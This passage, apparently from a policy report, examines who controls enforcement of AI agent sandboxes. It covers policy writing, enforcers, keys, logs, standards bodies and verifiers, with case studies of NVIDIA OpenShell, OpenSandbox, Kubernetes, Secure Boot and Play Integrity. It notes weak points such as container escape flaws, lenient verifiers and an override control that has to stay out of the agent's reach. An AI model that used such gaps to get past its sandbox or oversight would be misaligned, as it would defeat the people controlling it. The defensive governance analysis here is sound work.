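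Insurers have little data for setting prices. They can use years of claims to estimate how often warehouses burn down, but agents have been in wide use for only a short time and their abilities change every few months. A flaw in a popular runtime could also produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. An insurer would therefore want to know whether each customer has a sandbox, which runtime they use, and how quickly they install fixes.

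A wrong answer on an insurance application can leave a company without cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack. It alleged that its customer, the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that ticks a box marked "agents run in isolated sandboxes" takes the same risk if nobody has tested the sandboxes. The evidence required by point 5 of the longer clause would help it answer accurately.

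## Who controls enforcement

A contract can require a supplier to isolate an agent, but it does not settle who can change the rules, read the logs or withdraw approval from the software. A developer who runs an open-source sandbox on a personal laptop has most of these powers alone, while a company that rents sandboxes shares them with the cloud provider, the processor maker and whoever publishes the standard.

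### Six separate powers

The table divides control into six powers and shows who would normally hold each one if a company deployed an agent in a rented sandbox.

| Power | Who would normally hold it | Who else could gain it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | The deploying company, with users asking for exceptions | The state, by setting minimum rules, or the AI developer, through defaults that nobody changes |
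| Running the enforcer | The cloud provider | The AI developer, if it hosts the agent, or the deploying company, if it moves the work to its own machines |
| Holding the keys | The deploying company for passwords and tokens, the chip maker for the keys behind remote attestation | The cloud provider, if it can read the supervisor's memory |
| Reading the logs | The deploying company and the cloud provider | The state, by legal order. The AI developer sees whatever reaches its model |
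| Changing the specification | The foundation or company that publishes it | Cloud providers and AI developers, through seats on its board |
| Awarding the conformance mark | A foundation or certification body | The state, by accrediting assessors, or a chip maker, for its own platform |

The deploying company has the best claim to write the policy, because it knows the task and bears much of the loss if something goes wrong. Users can also share in the decision. According to *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), Salesforce connected OpenShell to its chat program, Slack, so that users can approve or reject an agent's requests for more access.

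Running the enforcer also brings commercial power. Whoever operates OpenShell can redirect an agent's model requests and so influence which AI developer gets the business.

Supervisor logs may reveal what a company is working on, and a foreign government may be able to get them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a suitable legal order can make an American cloud company hand over data it stores abroad.

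One company can also hold several of these powers. Microsoft makes MXC, runs a large cloud, sells coding agents and was a founding board member of the foundation that now hosts OpenSandbox.

### NVIDIA's platform

NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. More than 100 organisations are working with it, including Anthropic, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. On 1 December, NVIDIA named IBM, Databricks and Palantir among the companies that had adopted OpenShell.

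OpenShell has an Apache 2.0 licence (Abinaya, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners*). Anyone may use, change and sell the code without paying NVIDIA. The licence grants no general right to NVIDIA's trademarks, so a company that sold its own version would need another name for it.

The licence also doesn't give anyone a vote. The code is in NVIDIA's GitHub account, so NVIDIA decides who can approve changes, and it appears to have announced no board or voting rules for its partners. Outsiders do contribute, such as Red Hat, which calls itself a key contributor and wants to help standardise how companies manage agents. NVIDIA lists shared responsibility among AI labs, enterprises and hardware providers as one of the platform's five principles, but partners can share responsibility for safety without having a say over the code.

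Mascellino reports that OpenShell can be extended to processors from Arm and Intel, although NVIDIA has optimised it for its own chips. Sentry, which is optional, needs the BlueField-4 device and DOCA, NVIDIA's software kit for such devices. A rival chip maker would probably have to write its own equivalent.

In *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, Ashley (2026), writing for the advisory firm Futurum, noted that Claude Code and Codex run in OpenShell without modification. If companies adopted OpenShell as their standard environment, Ashley argued, NVIDIA would control the boundary around work done by its competitors' models. This slightly overstates NVIDIA's control over OpenShell, since each company writes its own policy and can stop taking NVIDIA's updates. The argument applies better to Sentry, because a customer cannot copy the hardware. Ashley wrote six months before the platform's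 launch, and Futurum does paid work for many technology companies.

### OpenSandbox and its foundation

Alibaba created OpenSandbox and then gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Xiaobin Xu of Alibaba explained in the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announcement that the company did not want to define the project's future alone. OpenSandbox has an Apache 2.0 licence and works with Docker and Kubernetes, so it does not tie users to one make of chip. According to PyTorchKR's *Docker와 Kubernetes를 같은 API로 다루는 에이전트 샌드박스 OpenSandbox, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026), the code has moved out of Alibaba's account, but several packages still carry Alibaba's name.

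Members of the Agentic AI Foundation do not have equal power, although the foundation describes its governance as vendor-neutral. It limits Platinum membership, which costs at least $350,000, to eight companies and guarantees each a board seat. The founding eight were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay at least $200,000 and elect a representative to a shared seat. Universities, charities and government bodies can join free as Associates but have no vote. The foundation had 305 members by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026), so the great majority have no board seat of their own.

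A Technical Committee reviews proposals for new projects. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) explains that the committee has one representative from each Platinum member and that anyone can watch its meetings. Nalley chairs the board and works for AWS. Each project has its own process for changing its code, so the committee would not normally decide what goes into the OpenSandbox protocol. But at least six of the eight founding companies sell agents or the sandboxes they run in. These companies know the subject well, and they would also have a reason to resist a requirement that their own products failed.

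The foundation has some protection against projects that effectively belong to one company. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) describes three project phases, the first confusingly called Sandbox. To reach the second, a project must have two unaffiliated organisations using it in production and code from at least two organisations over six months. A project that does not apply within twelve months faces a discussion about archiving it. The bar is fairly low, since a second company could meet the contribution requirement with a handful of changes while the original company's engineers wrote the rest.

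### Counting votes at the OCI and gVisor

The Open Container Initiative (OCI) is part of the Linux Foundation. It publishes its specifications under the Apache 2.0 license, and they do not depend on any particular make of chip. The maintainers of each specification, who approve changes to it, vote on its releases. An elected, nine-member Technical Oversight Board handles disputes the maintainers cannot settle and decides whether to add new projects.

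Voting rules can matter less than who employs the voters. gVisor, now a CNCF project, gives each employer one vote on matters such as strategy and new maintainers. The project acknowledges that this rule has no practical effect yet, because all its active maintainers work for one organisation.

Adding one independent maintainer would change little. Suppose ten maintainers at that organisation supported a new roadmap and the independent maintainer opposed it. The organisational vote would be tied at one each, and gVisor's rules break ties by counting individuals, so the roadmap would pass by ten votes to one. If two independent maintainers opposed it, the roadmap would fail by two organisational votes to one. Cortex, an open-source monitoring project, instead allows maintainers at any one company at most two votes in total, according to its *Governance*.

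### What a buyer could take to another supplier

The main argument that interoperability spreads control is that it makes switching providers easier. If a cloud provider raised its prices or weakened its isolation, a company whose agents used the OpenSandbox protocol could send the same requests to a competitor. That option alone may get the company better terms. In the EU, the Data Act also requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans most switching charges from January 2027.

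In the repository example, the disk image and the creation request could move unchanged, but the policy might not. NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent runtime lets me define security policies* (2026) presents OpenShell's policies as plain text files that a compliance team can read without knowing how the kernel works. But one section of the file is named after Landlock, a Linux feature. A supplier whose sandboxes ran on Windows would have to translate that section, and the translation might permit more than the original.

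The company would also have to connect its GitHub token to the new supervisor, approve a new set of attestation measurements and repeat its refusal tests. If the old supplier did not export its logs in a usable form, the company might lose the record of what its agents had done. Common interfaces make switching easier, but a company with thousands of agents could still find it cheaper to keep a mediocre supplier.

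### When everyone depends on the same code

Interoperability can also concentrate control. The easiest way for suppliers to support a specification is usually to reuse the code its designers have published. Once most suppliers do this, the code's behaviour, including its mistakes, becomes the real standard.

OpenSandbox's code is still unreliable when it receives many requests at once. Its developers give a start time of 64 milliseconds, but PyTorchKR explains that this is the median for sandboxes created one after another on a cluster with its caches already filled. With 20 requests at a time, only 51 of 100 succeeded. A supplier whose customers make many requests at once would need to improve the code or write its own.

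A shared security flaw concentrates losses in particular years, even if the average stays the same. Suppose 100 companies use 100 different runtimes, and each runtime independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of a flaw that attackers exploit before anyone fixes it. On average, one company a year is exposed to such an attack, and the chance of six or more in one year is below one in a thousand. If all 100 use the same runtime, the average is still one a year, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 are exposed.

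A popular runtime gets more testing, so its yearly risk may be lower. If sharing a runtime cut that risk to 0.1 per cent, the average loss would fall tenfold. Many companies would reasonably accept that trade-off, but a regulator or insurer might not, because it would face all 100 cases at once.

Enforcement software can also do harm without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A faulty update to a common supervisor could cut off every agent that relied on it, or silently stop enforcing a rule.

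### Certified Kubernetes

Kubernetes is the most encouraging precedent. Google gave it to CNCF in 2015, and CNCF started the Certified Kubernetes programme two years later. AWS, Google and Microsoft all certified competing services, and no major supplier broke away with an incompatible version. A customer can now move a simple application from one cloud to another with fairly modest changes. The programme's tests were probably not the only reason suppliers stayed compatible, since Kubernetes was already popular and they had much to lose by breaking away.

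Some of the lock-in moved to storage, load balancing and identity, which still differ between clouds. An application that relies on one provider's versions can be expensive to move. The conformance tests also leave out optional features, including network policy, which would be among the most important features for an agent's sandbox.

The comparison between Kubernetes compatibility and sandbox isolation is weakest on whether customers notice a supplier's failures. An incompatible Kubernetes service breaks customers' programs, so they notice and complain, but a sandbox with weak isolation can run every job correctly until somebody attacks it. Complaints helped keep Kubernetes compatible, but they would do much less to keep sandboxes secure.

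### Microsoft's signature in Secure Boot

Secure Boot is part of UEFI, the specification for the firmware that starts most modern PCs. The firmware checks the signature on each piece of start-up software and blocks any that isn't signed with a trusted key. The specification allows anyone's keys, but in practice nearly every PC maker installs Microsoft's because the machine has to start Windows.

When Secure Boot became common in 2012, Linux developers could ask users to change their firmware settings or ask Microsoft to sign their software. Most large distributions asked Microsoft. Microsoft signs a small program called shim, which then checks the distribution's own signatures. Volunteers from several distributions review each new shim first, so Microsoft does not make every judgement alone, but it still issues the signature.

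Microsoft has generally signed Linux software, and Linux has continued to run on ordinary PCs, but on terms Microsoft has set. For Windows 8, Microsoft required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn Secure Boot off, but for Windows 10 it left that choice to the manufacturer. Some business laptops later came with Microsoft's signature for outside software disabled until the owner changed a setting.

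In 2020 researchers disclosed a bug in GRUB, the program that starts most Linux systems. Because PCs accepted the shared signature, attackers could install a vulnerable, validly signed copy even on a PC that had only ever run Windows. Suppliers had to block the old versions, and some of the first fixes left servers unable to start. In August 2024 a Microsoft update that blocked old Linux start-up programs also stopped Linux from starting on some PCs that had both Windows and Linux installed.

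Agent sandboxes differ from PCs in three ways. A company can update its own verifier in minutes, whereas millions of PCs keep their trusted keys in firmware that their owners rarely update. Secure Boot checks only who signed the software, while an agent's supervisor makes new decisions throughout a job. And Microsoft gained its role because Windows dominated PCs. No company has a comparable hold over agent sandboxes yet, although NVIDIA's position in AI hardware could give it one if large customers began to require Sentry. A neutral sandbox interface would not prevent that, just as the neutral UEFI specification did not prevent Microsoft from holding the main signing key.

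### Google's Play Integrity checks

Play Integrity is a Google service that apps use to check the phone they run on. The app requests a verdict, and Google's servers report whether the phone runs a Google-certified version of Android, whether the app has been altered and whether the user got it from Google's store. The app's developer decides what to do with the verdict, and many banks block phones that fail.

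The service makes some fraud harder, since criminals often use modified apps or imitation phones, but it shuts out some well-protected devices. Google has not certified GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for stronger security, so it fails the level that many of these apps require. A certified phone can pass the same level after years without a security update. In 2025 Google made the strictest level require a recent update on newer versions of Android, but apps can still choose the weaker level.

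Instead of Google's verdict, app developers can use a lower-level Android attestation feature that reports which operating system a phone started with. GrapheneOS's developers have asked banks to use this feature to approve GrapheneOS. Few have, probably because Google's verdict is easier to use and the customers it excludes are a small minority.

A company that deploys agents is usually better placed than a phone owner, because it can choose who verifies the sandboxes it rents. It loses that advantage when an outside service requires a particular verifier. Suppose GitHub accepted an agent's push only with a token from one approved verifier. The developer in the repository example would then have to use a sandbox that this verifier recognised, however secure the existing one was. A verifier run by a cloud provider or chip maker could favour its owner's products without any change to the standard.

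### More than one implementation

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, requires at least two independent implementations that work together before a specification can reach its highest level. The Agentic AI Foundation counts organisations, not implementations, when deciding whether a project can move to the second phase, so a project could pass with only one codebase. A sandbox standard could require two separate implementations of every mandatory feature, which would expose requirements that only one supplier's design can meet.

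Container runtimes with separate code can still share flaws. In November 2025 runc's developers disclosed three flaws that could let a container escape. The developers of youki found similar problems in their Rust code, because it handled parts of container set-up in much the same way. A company that wants protection against a shared flaw would do better to combine or alternate between different designs, such as gVisor and a microVM. This takes more work, since its engineers have to maintain and test both.

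### Policies and logs that can move

A portable policy would describe results, such as "write only to this folder", and keep anything specific to Linux or Windows in a separate, clearly marked part. The refusal tests should move with the policy, so that a new supplier could use them to show the buyer that its translation of the policy blocks the same actions.

A standard could set a common format for logs and require the supplier to send the customer a copy as the work happens. A customer that receives the log only after dismissing the supplier has to rely on that supplier's goodwill. The standard should also limit who else can read the log, because a portable format is also easy for unauthorized readers to use.

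### A choice of verifiers

Whoever releases a credential should be able to choose the verifier. This requires chip makers to publish the format of their attestation tokens and the certificates needed to check them. An outside service such as GitHub could publish its conditions and accept any verifier that meets them.

Competition between verifiers may lead suppliers to look for the most lenient one. The service could limit this by occasionally sending each verifier evidence from a sandbox with a known fault and dropping any verifier that approves it. Even several good verifiers would depend on the chip maker whose key signs the token. Only supporting hardware from more than one maker would reduce that dependence, and Sentry does not currently do this.

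### Appealing a refusal

Withdrawing a certificate could stop a supplier's business overnight, so the supplier needs a way to challenge a mistake. The Cyber Resilience Act requires EU countries to provide a procedure for appealing the decisions of independent assessors. A private programme could adopt the same rule, with written reasons, a deadline and an appeal heard by people who didn't make the original decision. If the dispute concerns an exploitable flaw, the withdrawal should stay in force until the appeal is decided. If it concerns paperwork or fees, the supplier could reasonably keep the certification mark until then.

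The company that runs the agents needs a faster form of appeal. An owner who disagrees with Microsoft's list can turn off Secure Boot and ignore the list on that machine, which works as a crude appeal. A deploying company could have a similar right to override an outside verifier for its own sandboxes, though not for a third party's service. The control would have to be out of the agent's reach, and each use should be logged, since an attacker would find the override as useful as the owner does.
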